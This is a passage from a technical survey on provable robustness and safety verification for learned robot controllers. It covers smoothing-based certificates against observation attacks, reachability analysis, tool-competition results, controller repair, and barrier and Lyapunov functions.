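The chance of a sampling error also grows over the run. Wu and colleagues allow a 5% chance of error at each state, which gives an overall confidence of 0.95^N if the attacker can act at N states. They expect N to be small, but their threat model permits an attack at every step, and over 200 steps the confidence falls to about 0.00004. Lowering the chance of error at each state to 0.05/200 would raise the overall confidence to about 95%. This would take about 2.8 times as many samples per state for one 200-step branch, and slightly more for a larger tree.

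### Other kinds of attack

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) treats an attack as a change in the probabilities of whole runs. It measures this change with a divergence, a number that is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. It then looks for the lowest mean reward among all distributions within a given divergence of the one without an attack. There are infinitely many such distributions, but a standard mathematical transformation reduces the search to two unknown numbers. Which divergence is suitable depends on how the attacker is limited.

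For attacks limited by their Euclidean length, Mu and colleagues report higher guarantees than policy smoothing gives, especially in Freeway with large budgets. The advantage shrinks as the noise grows. It must come from how the two programs choose thresholds and allow for sampling error, or from a mistake in one of them, because no valid method that uses only the distribution of scores can guarantee a higher mean than the policy-smoothing formula does. In a one-step game whose reward falls as one noisy pixel gets brighter, for example, an attack of length B can lower the probability of reaching each score by exactly the amount in that formula.

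ReCePS also covers an attacker with a limit on the sum of the absolute changes to all the observations. It uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For two Gaussians a distance ε apart, this is 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1, as Li and colleagues write it. (The version printed by Mu and colleagues gives 0.32 even when there is no attack, so it must be a misprint.) With ε = σ the distance is 0.38, which guarantees that a success rate of 0.95 falls no lower than 0.57. Policy smoothing gives a better guarantee of 0.74. Its ordinary theorem applies with B = ε, because the length of a perturbation is never greater than the sum of its absolute changes.

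The more useful addition is attacks on actions, in which the attacker may change the robot's chosen action at a limited number of steps. The robot protects itself by sometimes picking a different action at random. Suppose there are two possible actions and the robot switches to the other one a quarter of the time. If the attacker has to interfere before the random draw, a single change makes any given run at most three times as likely. A failure rate of 1% can then rise to at most 3% after one change and 9% after two. Mu and colleagues calculated their bound with another divergence, the Rényi divergence, and tested it on cart-pole. The drawback is that the robot deliberately chooses the worse action at some steps, which few people would accept from a robot carrying a full cup.

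### Penalising variation between runs

If the arm scores 100 points in 95% of its runs and 0 in the rest, its mean is 95, higher than that of an arm that always scores 90. Li and colleagues certify a quantity that reverses this ranking. For a total reward X and a negative number β, it is

(1/β) · log E[exp(βX)],

which is approximately the mean plus β/2 times the variance. With β = −0.05, the unreliable arm gets 57 and the steady one 90. An attack with B/σ = 0.5 could lower the unreliable arm's mean from 95 to 87, and its risk-averse value from 57 to 40.

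Li and colleagues adapted the method of ReCePS and tested it on cart-pole, a simulated Moon landing and a problem about when to replace a machine. They also trained policies with different values of β. Moderately risk-averse training generally gave higher guarantees than ordinary training, even when the certificate was for the plain average, but too much risk aversion made the policies overly cautious and lowered the guarantees. The advantage was greatest for large budgets, where the guarantees are weak. In the landing task, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 and the budgets went up to 1. At a budget of 0.5, which is ten standard deviations, an outcome with a 99.99% chance can become almost impossible. A valid bound at that budget therefore cannot be much higher than the worst reward that noisy runs produce.

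Both papers assume that the attacker spends the whole budget on the first observation. Kumar and colleagues justify this with a proof, which also justifies it for attacks limited by length or by the sum of absolute changes. But Li and colleagues state their method for a wider family of limits, and under some of these an attacker does better by spreading the budget out. If the limit applies to the fourth root of the summed fourth powers, for example, spreading the attack over 100 steps makes it 3.2 times as long as putting everything into the first. A certificate that considers only the first step would miss that attack. Li and colleagues' tests on the landing task use only the two limits for which the assumption is sound.

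### Training for a larger guarantee

A smoothed policy needs training with noise, or it performs badly once the noise is added. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) argue in *CAMP in the Odyssey* that training with noise alone doesn't optimize for the certificate. Their method trains a Q-network to enlarge the gap between its highest and second-highest Q-values on noisy observations, because a larger gap makes the choice of action harder to change. Adding this objective directly to ordinary Q-learning made the network overestimate future rewards. They therefore train a second network in the usual way, and train the first to choose the same actions while widening the gap.

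The certificate still comes from policy smoothing, using 10,000 noisy episodes, so a flaw in the theory behind the training could lower the guarantee but not make it false.

Wang and colleagues compared the method with ordinary noisy training on cart-pole, Highway and three Atari games, all with discrete actions. The largest gain was in a version of cart-pole that uses five frames, where the guaranteed reward at σ = 0.4 doubled for total budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. Results also improved clearly on Highway, but less on the Atari games. Training took about twice as long in most tasks. For Pong, it took 28 hours instead of 13 on one graphics processor.

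They also recorded the smallest gap between the top two Q-values in 10,000 cart-pole games. It was zero with ordinary noisy training and never more than about 0.0002 with their training method. Each of these policies therefore reaches some moment when a tiny change can alter the action. A certificate that must hold at every frame would fail, but the guarantee for the whole episode can still be high.

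The Atari budgets are small. In Freeway, the improvement was clearest for total budgets between 0.15 and 0.4. A budget of 0.4 lets the attacker change every pixel of a single image in the whole game by 1.2 brightness levels out of 255. The 2020 frame certificates for Freeway covered a change of one level in every frame, though only for the starting conditions tested.

| Method | What it guarantees | Limit on the attack | Actions tested |
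|---|---|---|---|
| Policy smoothing, Kumar and colleagues | Probability of success or mean reward | Total length over the run | Discrete, and continuous in Mountain Car |
| CROP global, Wu and colleagues | Mean or percentile of the reward | Length at each step | Discrete |
| CROP tree search, Wu and colleagues | Lowest reward from one start | Length at each step | Discrete |
| ReCePS, Mu and colleagues | Mean reward | Total length, sum of changes, or number of altered actions | Discrete, and continuous in Mountain Car |
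| CAMP, Wang and colleagues | Mean reward, after special training | Total length over the run | Discrete |
| Risk-averse extension, Li and colleagues | Mean reward with a penalty for variation | Total length or sum of changes | Discrete |

### What a robot's owner would get

The policy smoothing proof holds for any kind of action, but the evidence for continuous actions in these five papers comes from Mountain Car. In that task, the policy receives a position and a speed and outputs one acceleration. The simulated point robot with filtered actions in the previous section is a second case. None of the five papers reports a test on a physical robot.

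Running 10,000 ten-second carries would take 28 hours, not counting the time to put the cup back, but 100 runs are enough for a usable result. If none of them fails, the engineer can be 95% confident that p is at least 0.97, which guarantees a success rate of at least one half up to B = 1.9σ. With 10,000 runs and no failures, that limit rises only to 3.43σ. In both cases, p applies only to the table, lighting and starting positions used in the runs, so the engineer would have to estimate it again for a new kitchen.

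A larger σ can lower the success rate but give a better guarantee when B is large. Suppose the arm succeeds in 95% of runs with σ = 0.2, but in only 80% with σ = 0.6. For B = 0.2, the smaller noise gives the better guarantee, 0.74 against 0.69. For B = 0.5, the larger noise does, with 0.50 against 0.20. The owner can recover some of the lost performance by filtering out part of the noise before the policy acts, since the proof allows any processing after the noise is added.

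For a camera, the budgets are far too small to cover a sticker. If a sticker changes 1,000 of the image's pixel values by half the brightness range, the perturbation has a length of 16 in one image and 158 over 100 images. With σ = 0.2, that is 790 standard deviations. The method is better suited to a robot that receives the cup's position as a few numbers from another component. If that position is never wrong by more than 1 mm and the robot adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm, then B = σ after 100 steps, and a success rate of 0.95 can't fall below 0.74.

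An agent can meet a guarantee about reward and still collide, as in the example with 100 points for delivery and a 10-point penalty. An engineer can avoid this by defining success as "no collision", but the guarantee then only limits how often collisions happen, and that limit rises quickly when collisions are rare to begin with.

| Collision rate without an attack | Highest rate for B = σ | Highest rate for B = 2σ |
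|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 64% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 14% |
| 0.0001% | 0.009% | 0.3% |

In the last row, an attack with B = σ could make collisions 87 times as frequent, and the engineer would need millions of runs just to establish the starting rate.

Certifying a long task in stages would reduce how much its length weakens the guarantee. Suppose the 400-step task consists of 25 stages of 16 steps. Without an attack, each stage succeeds with probability 0.998 from every state in which the previous stage can successfully end, so the whole task succeeds 95% of the time. With ε = 0.05 and σ = 0.2 again, each stage has B = σ, which lowers its guaranteed success probability to 0.970. The guarantee for the whole task is then 0.970^25, or about 46%, instead of 0.04%. But test runs from sampled starting positions don't establish that a stage succeeds with probability 0.998 from every such state, and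 an attack in one stage may leave the arm in states that none of those runs contained. The engineer first has to find a set that contains every state in which a stage can begin.

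## Can every state the robot might reach be enclosed?

Reachability analysis computes, for each step of a run, a set that contains every state the robot can be in. The true set usually has a complicated shape, so the algorithm encloses it in a simpler one, such as a box. For the arm with the cup, it works as follows:

1. Choose a box B_0 that contains every permitted starting state, for example every cup position within 2 cm of the mark.
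2. Bound the policy's action over all states in B_t, for instance by bound propagation.
3. Push B_t and the range of actions through the dynamics f, and enclose all the results in a new box, B_{t+1}.
4. Check that B_{t+1} doesn't touch the unsafe region, and repeat from step 2 until the horizon T.

If no box touches the unsafe region, no run that starts in B_0 can enter it. If a box does touch it, the result is inconclusive, because the arm may never reach the part of the box that overlaps the unsafe region. Many verification tools therefore also simulate runs to look for a real violation.

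The arm could also hit an obstacle between two steps. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) rule this out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* with a second set, the tube. It contains every state the system passes through between one command and the next.

Observation error enlarges the set used in step 2 but not the one used in step 3. If the measured cup position can be off by up to 5 mm in each direction, the engineer bounds the policy's action over a box that extends 5 mm beyond B_t on every side. Step 3 still applies the physics to B_t itself. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) includes this kind of measurement noise, along with disturbances to the motion. The error can take any value within its bounds at every step, so the guarantee also covers an adaptive attacker.

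### Why the boxes grow

Let x be the cup's sideways deviation from its path, in centimetres, and suppose that the policy corrects half of it at each step:

x' = x + u, with u = −0.5x.

If the deviation x lies in [−1, 1], the next deviation lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. The algorithm correctly finds that the policy's correction u lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. But if it then treats x and u as independent, it must include the case x = 1, u = 0.5, although the policy never pushes the cup further out. The computed range for the next deviation is therefore [−1.5, 1.5]. After ten steps, the true deviation is at most 0.001 cm, while the computed bound is 58 cm.

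Early tools for closed loops often computed bounds on the network and passed them to a separate program that handled the physics. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that these approaches often had large over-approximation errors.

Boxes can grow even when every step is computed exactly. Suppose the coffee in the cup sloshes without friction. On a suitably scaled graph of its tilt against its speed, the state moves in a circle, say by 45 degrees per step. A square of possible states with sides of length 2 turns into a diamond of the same size. The smallest upright box around that diamond has sides of length 2√2. The next step rotates this larger box, and enclosing the result multiplies the sides by √2 again. After ten steps the sides are (√2)^10 = 32 times as long, and the area is 1,024 times as large. The true set has turned by 450 degrees,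 which brings it back to the original square. Engineers call this growth the wrapping effect.

### Shapes that keep more information

A zonotope avoids both problems in these examples. It is a set of points

c + α_1 g_1 + … + α_k g_k,

where c is the centre, the vectors g_i are called generators, and each coefficient α_i can be anything from −1 to 1. Rotating the sloshing states just rotates the two generators, so no enclosing box is needed. For the sideways deviation, the algorithm writes x = α and u = −0.5α. Because both use the same α, their sum is 0.5α and the range is exactly [−0.5, 0.5]. An observation error of up to 0.1 cm gets its own coefficient β, which gives x' = 0.5α − 0.05β and a range of [−0.55, 0.55]. Repeating this calculation shows that the deviation settles at no more than 0.1 cm.

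Each nonlinear unit in a neural network adds some error. If the input z of a ReLU lies in [−1, 1], the output lies within 0.25 of the line 0.5z + 0.25. The zonotope uses this line in place of the ReLU and adds a new generator of length 0.25 to cover the difference. A network with 192 such units can add 192 generators at every step. Tools must eventually merge some of them, which enlarges the set further.

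Taylor models describe the state as a polynomial in the starting values plus a small interval that contains the remaining error. For angles up to 0.5 rad, for example, sin(z) equals z − z³/6 to within 0.0003. Polynomials like this suit the curved motion of joints and vehicles better than straight lines do.

Linear relaxations bound the policy's output between two linear functions of its input. CROWN, the method behind several current tools, computes these functions by working backwards through the network. If the algorithm substitutes them into the dynamics before it computes a range, the terms in x can cancel, as they do for the cup.

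The algorithm loses all of these gains if it puts a box around the set after each step and starts the next step from that box. *Closing the Loop* (2026) calls this procedure concrete reachability. The alternative, symbolic reachability, bounds each state with linear functions of the starting state and the errors from all earlier steps. This preserves the relations between coordinates and between times, but the calculation grows with every step. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) also builds symbolic sets over several steps, using optimization problems with both continuous and whole-number variables.

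For some systems, the exact reachable set can be computed. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses hybrid zonotopes, in which some coefficients can only be −1 or 1, to represent both branches of a ReLU without error. The size of the description grows in proportion to the number of ReLUs whose input can have either sign, summed over all steps. With N such coefficients, the set can have up to 2^N pieces, so the paper also offers an over-approximation with a fixed limit on their number.

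### The price of splitting

Splitting B_0 into smaller boxes reduces the looseness in any of these methods. If an engineer cuts the cup's range [−1, 1] into m equal pieces and analyses each one with the crude independent treatment, the combined result is

[−(0.5 + 1/m), 0.5 + 1/m].

Splitting the set into ten pieces gives [−0.6, 0.6], close to the true [−0.5, 0.5]. The pieces grow again over a longer run, so *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) splits the set anew at every step.

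The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Splitting each variable's range into ten pieces makes 100 boxes for a pendulum with an angle and a speed, 10,000 for a system with four variables, and 10^12 for a drone with twelve. The arm has a position and a speed for each of seven joints, so even two pieces per variable would make 16,384 boxes, and the cup would add more. Tools therefore split only the variables that matter most.

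### The annual comparison of tools

Developers of closed-loop verifiers have compared their tools each year since 2019 in ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition with a category for neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved boundaries. CROWN-Reach combines linear relaxations of the network with Taylor models of the physics. JuliaReach combines zonotopes with Taylor models, and immrax uses intervals and polytopes, which are sets with flat faces.

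The 12 benchmarks have between 2 and 12 state variables each. No controller has more than 1,000 neurons or more than 5 hidden layers. The table covers 10 of the benchmarks and gives computing times from the 2026 competition, where all tools ran on the same server.

| Benchmark | State variables | Control steps | Tools with a proof | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 20 | 3 | 0.6–4 s |
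| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 4 | 0.1–3 s |
| Unicycle (a simple car) | 4 | 50 | 3 | 7–11 s |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | 6 | 30 | 3 | 3–7 s |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 30 | 2 | 135 s and 412 s |
| Navigation, training on sets | 4 | 30 | 4 | 2–33 s |
| Double pendulum, one of two controllers | 4 | 20 | 2 | 67 s and 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 2 | 33 s and 3,466 s |
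| Airplane | 12 | 20 | None; 3 found a violation | 2–7 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | None | – |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | None for the full starting set | – |

The report lists results as "verified", "falsified" or "unknown", and it lists no timeouts. When a tool fails, its reachable sets have usually become too large. On the docking task, simulated runs of the controller look stable, but CORA's reachable set grows rapidly over the 40 steps. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety rule, a speed limit that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. JuliaReach can prove that the controller obeys this rule if the range of starting velocities is halved.

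The cart-pole receives a new command every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the frequent updates make the enclosing sets too loose. CORA obtained a proof after the starting range of each of the four variables was shrunk to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume. For the quadrotor, JuliaReach needs ranges 100 times narrower in each of six variables, or 10^−12 of the original volume. CROWN-Reach handles the full starting set by splitting it into 1,024 parts, and the computation takes almost an hour.

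The number of state variables alone doesn't determine how hard a system is to verify. Two tools verify a quadrotor with twelve state variables, but nobody has solved the docking problem, which has four. The quadrotor's controller brings it to a target height and holds it there, and six of its variables start at exactly zero.

Progress between the two most recent competitions was mostly in speed. The 2025 competition, described in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), used the same benchmarks and included a fifth tool, NNV. The four tools that returned in 2026 solved nearly the same set of problems as before, but JuliaReach cut its time for the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

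The single pendulum also shows how much a proof depends on the model. Three tools model the controller as holding each command until the next update, as the benchmark specifies, and prove that the pendulum meets its requirement. But immrax models the controller as adjusting the command continuously, and finds a starting state from which the same network fails.

These results are limited evidence about attacks because the controllers receive the exact state. Almost all the uncertainty is in the starting position, though the unicycle's acceleration also has a disturbance of at most 0.0001. A guarantee against observation error requires enlarging the policy's input set at every step. This would further enlarge the computed reachable sets, which are already too large on the hardest benchmarks.

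### Training a policy that is easier to verify

The two navigation controllers have the same architecture, but one was trained by ordinary reinforcement learning and the other on whole sets of states. CORA needs 412 seconds for the first and 2.3 seconds for the second. CROWN-Reach has to split the starting set into 640 parts for the first, but only 25 for the second.

Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, include the reachability calculation in training. At each training step, they compute the boxes B_1 to B_T with CROWN and penalise boxes that are large, touch an obstacle or lie far from the goal. Ordinary gradient descent can shrink the boxes because they depend smoothly enough on the network's weights.

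Two policies were trained for a simple vehicle, one with a strong penalty on the volume of the boxes and one with a weak penalty. The vehicle behaved almost identically under both, but the boxes were much tighter with the strong penalty. In another test, a simulated quadrotor with six state variables reached its goal in 20 steps, and all its computed boxes avoided two obstacles. The penalties don't guarantee a safe policy, so the engineer still has to check the final boxes.

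This is an option for someone training a small controller from scratch. Someone who already has a trained policy would have to change it, and might prefer to change as little as possible.

### Repairing a controller that fails

Kresse and colleagues propose ReachECO, a method that uses a failed verification to identify which actions to change. It works on controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and take one fixed action in each. The verifier can read off the action in each cell, so it doesn't have to bound a network's output. The example controllers are built from small lookup tables instead of ordinary neurons, but can still be trained by gradient descent.

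ReachECO computes reachable boxes forward in time until one of them leads into the unsafe region. It then tries other actions for that box. If none helps, the mistake happened earlier, as when a car is already going too fast to stop before an obstacle. The method then goes back one step and looks for an action that allows a safe continuation over two steps, then three, and so on. It also records states from which no allowed action can prevent a failure, so that later searches avoid them.

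Different failures may require different actions in the same cell, so a constraint solver searches for a single assignment of actions that fixes every failure, preferably one close to the original controller. ReachECO then repeats the forward analysis because the repaired controller visits different states.

Kresse and colleagues prove that every controller ReachECO certifies is safe for the stated horizon, and that the procedure always ends, though it may return "unknown". They also prove a limited form of completeness. ReachECO finds a certified controller if some assignment of the actions it tries would pass the verifier's over-approximate check and the constraint solver has enough time.

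Kresse and colleagues tested ReachECO on three tasks. In a version of adaptive cruise control with two state variables, it repaired all five controllers. Given only that a collision is unsafe, it took 19 seconds on average and changed the action in about 13% of the cells. When it was also given the exact set of states from which a crash is unavoidable, it took 2 seconds and changed 8% of the cells. Retraining the same kind of controller on the failures, with the same information, took 25 seconds and changed 97% of the cells. The repairs also raised the mean reward from 2,434 to 3,861. These guarantees hold for any length of time because the reachable sets stopped growing.

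The second task was spacecraft docking, with a larger starting region than in ARCH-COMP and a requirement to follow each run until the spacecraft docks, which took more than 850 steps. ReachECO certified all three controllers, taking 15 to 65 minutes for each. One needed no changes, one needed changes in 5 cells, and one needed changes in 3,309 cells, which is less than a thousandth of a percent of the total. Before repair, the third controller was safe in only 76% of simulated runs from the starting region. The ARCH-COMP benchmark itself remains unsolved because its controller is an ordinary neural network, which ReachECO can't repair.

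In the third task, a simulated car had to pass two obstacles. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 sampled runs, but the reachability analysis found a possible collision at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, which was enough to obtain a safety proof for the new controller. Some of those cells lie in regions that the sampled runs almost never visited. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the original actions there were dangerous in rare cases or the boxes were too loose.

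In all three tasks, the controller receives the exact state. If the observation could be wrong, a state near the edge of a cell might trigger the neighbouring cell's action, and the verifier would have to follow both actions. The tasks have at most four state variables, and Kresse and colleagues name higher dimensions as the most important remaining challenge.

### Working backwards from a collision

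Hamilton–Jacobi reachability starts from the failure and computes the states that can lead to it. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies this method to controllers whose observations may be wrong. The paper represents the observed state as x + e, where x is the true state and e is any error within a stated bound.

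Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest collision, negative if the robot has already collided. The method computes V_t(x), the smallest value of l that the worst sequence of errors can cause from step t onwards. At the horizon, V_T(x) = l(x). For earlier steps, the discrete version of the calculation is

V_t(x) = min( l(x), min_e V_{t+1}(f(x, π(x + e))) ).

The robot is safe if it starts in a state where V_0 is positive. The algorithm stores V at grid points instead of enclosing sets in boxes, so the boundary between safe and unsafe states can have any shape the grid can resolve.

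The minimum over e is easy to compute for a simple controller. For a neural network, Lin and colleagues first use bound propagation to find the range of actions that the permitted errors can cause at each grid point. They then take the minimum over all actions in that range. This can make a safe state look unsafe, but not the reverse.

In one test, an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s had to stay within 10 m of the centreline. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering command. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on simulated images and chose bounds that covered a given share of them. With bounds covering 99.68% of the errors, they verified that the aircraft stays on the runway for 20 seconds. With bounds covering 99.7%, the original controller was unsafe, but some controllers with different steering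 gains were safe.

The proof assumes that no error exceeds the bounds, but the bounds cover only 99.68% of errors. If the camera took ten images a second and their errors were independent, a 20-second run would have a 47% chance of containing at least one error outside the bounds. Such an error wouldn't necessarily cause an accident, but the proof wouldn't apply to that run.

The other test used a rover that navigates in the dark. Its position error grows by 10 cm per second and returns to zero when the rover switches on its headlights, which uses a lot of energy. Lin and colleagues computed how long the rover could safely drive without light from each state and used the result to decide when to switch the lights on. They also simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from every grid point, but the simulations missed many states that the calculation showed to be unsafe.

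In a simplified version with fixed errors of 0.5 m in position and 0.1 rad in heading, they compared the Hamilton–Jacobi method with NNV, which put a box around its set after every step. Both methods computed the states from which a collision was possible. NNV's set was 1.9 times as large for a horizon of 0.5 seconds and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds, an example of the wrapping effect in a realistic system. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while the Hamilton–Jacobi calculation took under half a minute on one graphics card.

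The amount of computation again grows with the number of state variables. The aircraft has three, so 101 grid points per variable make about a million points, and each calculation took at most two seconds. Six variables would require about 10^12 points, and the quadrotor's twelve would require about 10^24. Values between grid points are approximations, so a strict proof would need a bound on the numerical error.

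### What no algorithm can supply

Exact reachability has a theoretical limit for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches between modes, such as "gripper open" and "gripper closed". In *What's decidable about hybrid automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1995) proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether it can reach a given state. This is true even for simple systems whose variables are all clocks running at the same speed, except for one stopwatch that can pause.

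The theorem covers runs of any length and a whole class of systems, so a general tool must sometimes return "unknown" or run forever. A proof for one particular robot arm over 100 steps may still be possible. For fixed horizons, the obstacle is usually the amount of computation needed to keep the sets tight.

Every method here also needs the dynamics f, or bounds that contain them. Engineers can write equations for a pendulum or a spacecraft, but rarely for a cup sliding on a wet table, so they may learn f from data instead. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) computes reachable sets for systems in which neural networks represent both the controller and the dynamics. The program runs in parallel on graphics processors and handles up to 72 dimensions. Shen and Chou tested it on drones and on robots that push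 objects, including real hardware. The sets are valid under bounded uncertainty, so engineers still have to bound the learned model's error.

Contact makes such a bound hard to find. Suppose the gripper moves towards a resting cup at 10 cm/s. When they touch, the cup's speed jumps from zero to about 10 cm/s. Two states that differ by a tenth of a millimetre can therefore lead to very different next states, so no finite Lipschitz constant holds for this step. A continuous learned model can only approximate the jump, so its error is largest at the moment of contact.

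If the current box contains both touching and non-touching states, the next box must include both speeds and everything between them. The algorithm can follow the two cases separately, but ten uncertain contacts could then produce 1,024 sets. None of the 12 ARCH-COMP benchmarks involves contact, but the arm's task begins with grasping a cup and ends with putting it down.

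## Can a guarantee hold beyond a fixed time limit?

For the cruise controllers that Kresse and colleagues repaired, the safety guarantee had no time limit, because the reachable sets eventually stopped growing. An engineer can also look for such a set directly. Let g(x, w) be the state that follows x after one step of the closed loop, where w stands for the observation error and any other disturbance at that step. A set S is invariant if

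g(x, w) ∈ S for every x in S and every permitted w.

A run that starts in S is still in S after one step, and therefore after every later step. If S contains no unsafe state, the run never becomes unsafe. The engineer has to analyse only one step, but must do so from every state in S. As with reachable sets, the guarantee also covers an adaptive attacker.

In the zonotope example, the cup's sideways deviation settled at no more than 0.1 cm. The interval [−0.1, 0.1] is invariant because 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.1.

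The set of all currently safe states is usually not invariant. A car 3 m from a wall and driving toward it at 10 m/s has not crashed yet, but it can no longer stop in time, so S has to leave out such states.

### A car in front of a wall

Suppose a car drives at speed v towards a wall at distance d, and its brakes can slow it by b = 5 m/s². It needs v²/(2b) to stop, which is 10 m at 10 m/s. The function

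h(d, v) = d − v²/(2b)

gives the distance that would be left after an emergency stop. Let S contain the states in which h is at least zero. If the car brakes fully for τ seconds, it travels vτ − bτ²/2, and its stopping distance shrinks by exactly the same amount. So h doesn't change, and the car stays in S.

The car doesn't have to brake all the time. It may accelerate at a rate a for the next τ seconds if h will still be at least zero afterwards, which requires

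d ≥ v²/(2b) + (1 + a/b)(vτ + aτ²/2).

With τ = 0.1 s and a speed of 10 m/s, the car needs 11 m to keep its speed for another step and 11.4 m to accelerate at 2 m/s².

Now suppose the measured distance may be wrong by up to 0.5 m and the measured speed by up to 0.5 m/s. A car measured at 10 m/s may be moving at 10.5 m/s and need 11.0 m to stop, and the wall may be 0.5 m closer than it appears. The safe distance rises from 10 m to about 11.5 m, not counting reaction time. At 30 m/s it rises from 90 m to about 93.5 m, because the speed error alone adds about 3 m.

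The car brakes unless the measurements prove that the proposed acceleration is safe. Braking keeps the true state in S whatever the sensors show, so errors within the stated bounds can make the car brake earlier than necessary but never too late.

The extra margin for sensor errors doesn't cover mistakes about the physics. If a wet road reduces the braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 12.5 m to stop from 10 m/s, but it allowed only 11.5 m, including the margin.

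### Lyapunov and barrier functions

Control engineers call h a barrier function. It is negative in every unsafe state, and in discrete time it has to satisfy

h(g(x, w)) ≥ (1 − α) h(x) whenever h(x) ≥ 0,

for some α between 0 and 1 and every permitted w. If h(x) is at least zero, the right-hand side is too, so the next state is again in S. The number α limits how fast the robot may approach the boundary. With α = 0.1, the remaining margin can shrink by at most 10% per step.

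A barrier function shows that a robot stays out of trouble, but not that it gets anywhere. A Lyapunov function V can show that it arrives. V is zero at the target state x*, positive everywhere else, and shrinks at every step. Without disturbances, the condition is

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x), with κ between 0 and 1.

Let S be the set of states in some box B where V is below a limit ρ. Suppose the condition holds throughout S and no step from S leaves B. If x is in S, then V(g(x)) ≤ V(x) < ρ, so g(x) is also in S. The condition therefore applies at every step, and after t steps V is at most (1 − κ)^t times its starting value, so the robot approaches x*. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the robot approaches x*, and S is a certified part of it.

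If disturbances can raise V by as much as c at each step, the robot may never settle exactly at x*. But if ρ ≥ c/κ and no step leaves B, the states with V ≤ ρ still form an invariant set, because (1 − κ)ρ + c ≤ ρ. The bound on V follows the earlier recursion for growing errors, with L = 1 − κ and V in place of the distance between two runs. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) puts this condition and several related ones into a form that a neural network verifier can check.

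### Learning the function and then checking it

For a car and a wall, the physics suggests a suitable h. For a drone with a neural network policy, there is usually no obvious V, so researchers train it, often together with the policy. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, used this procedure:

1. Choose a form for V that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, whatever the trained weights are.
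2. Search the box B for states that violate the remaining conditions, using a gradient-based attack.
3. Train the policy and V on all the violations found so far, and repeat from step 2.
4. When the attack finds no more violations, run a verifier over the whole box.

Only the last step proves anything. The verifier checks the conditions by branch and bound.

Such verifiers work on boxes, while S has a curved boundary that depends on V. Earlier methods required V to shrink throughout B and then certified the largest level set of V that fits inside. Yang and colleagues instead use the verifier to check that each state in B either has V ≥ ρ, and so lies outside S, or satisfies the conditions. They illustrate the difference with a two-dimensional system that moves 10% closer to its target at every step, with the squared distance as V. The whole square B is invariant, but the older method certifies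 only the circle inside it, or 79% of the area. The corresponding ball fills 8% of the box in six dimensions and 0.03% in twelve. For a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, training under the older condition never succeeded, because the attack kept finding violations.

Verification took 33 seconds for a pendulum and 1.1 hours for the quadrotor, which has six state variables. Both controllers received the exact state.

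Yang and colleagues also proved stability for output-feedback controllers, which receive only part of the state. A second network, the observer, estimates the full state from the sensor readings. The verifier has to treat the estimation error as part of the state, which gives it more variables to split. Verification took 94 seconds for a pendulum with only its angle measured, and 8.9 hours for a quadrotor that had to hold its height using six lidar (laser distance) readings.

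These proofs allow uncertainty only in the starting state and the observer's first estimate. They assume exact sensors, so they don't cover an attack on the lidar. Yang and colleagues also found that an earlier group's verification program had skipped part of the box for a six-variable aircraft. After they corrected the program, it could no longer verify that aircraft.

Later work has mainly enlarged the certified regions. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports a region for the planar quadrotor that has, on average, more than 150,000 times the volume of the previous best. This system has six state variables, so the increase corresponds to a region about seven times as wide in each direction. The method also produced a working controller for a quadrotor with twelve state variables, but its verifier scales poorly to systems of that size.

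*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) proves contraction within a region for a quadrotor with ten state variables, using a learned measure of distance. The method checks a whole box of states at once by testing 1,024 corner cases in parallel (2^n for n state variables). Training took less than ten minutes and produced the controller, the distance measure and a verified region.

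Scaling further is still difficult. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) builds more of the required properties into the network's structure, so fewer conditions need to be verified, but it leaves higher-dimensional systems to future work. All these controllers take a few state variables or distances as input, not a camera image.

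### Random disturbances

A gust of wind that follows a normal distribution has no maximum size, so a proof can't exclude every gust that would push a drone out of S. It can still limit the probability. Suppose V is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and doesn't increase on average:

E[V(x_{t+1}) | x_t] ≤ V(x_t).

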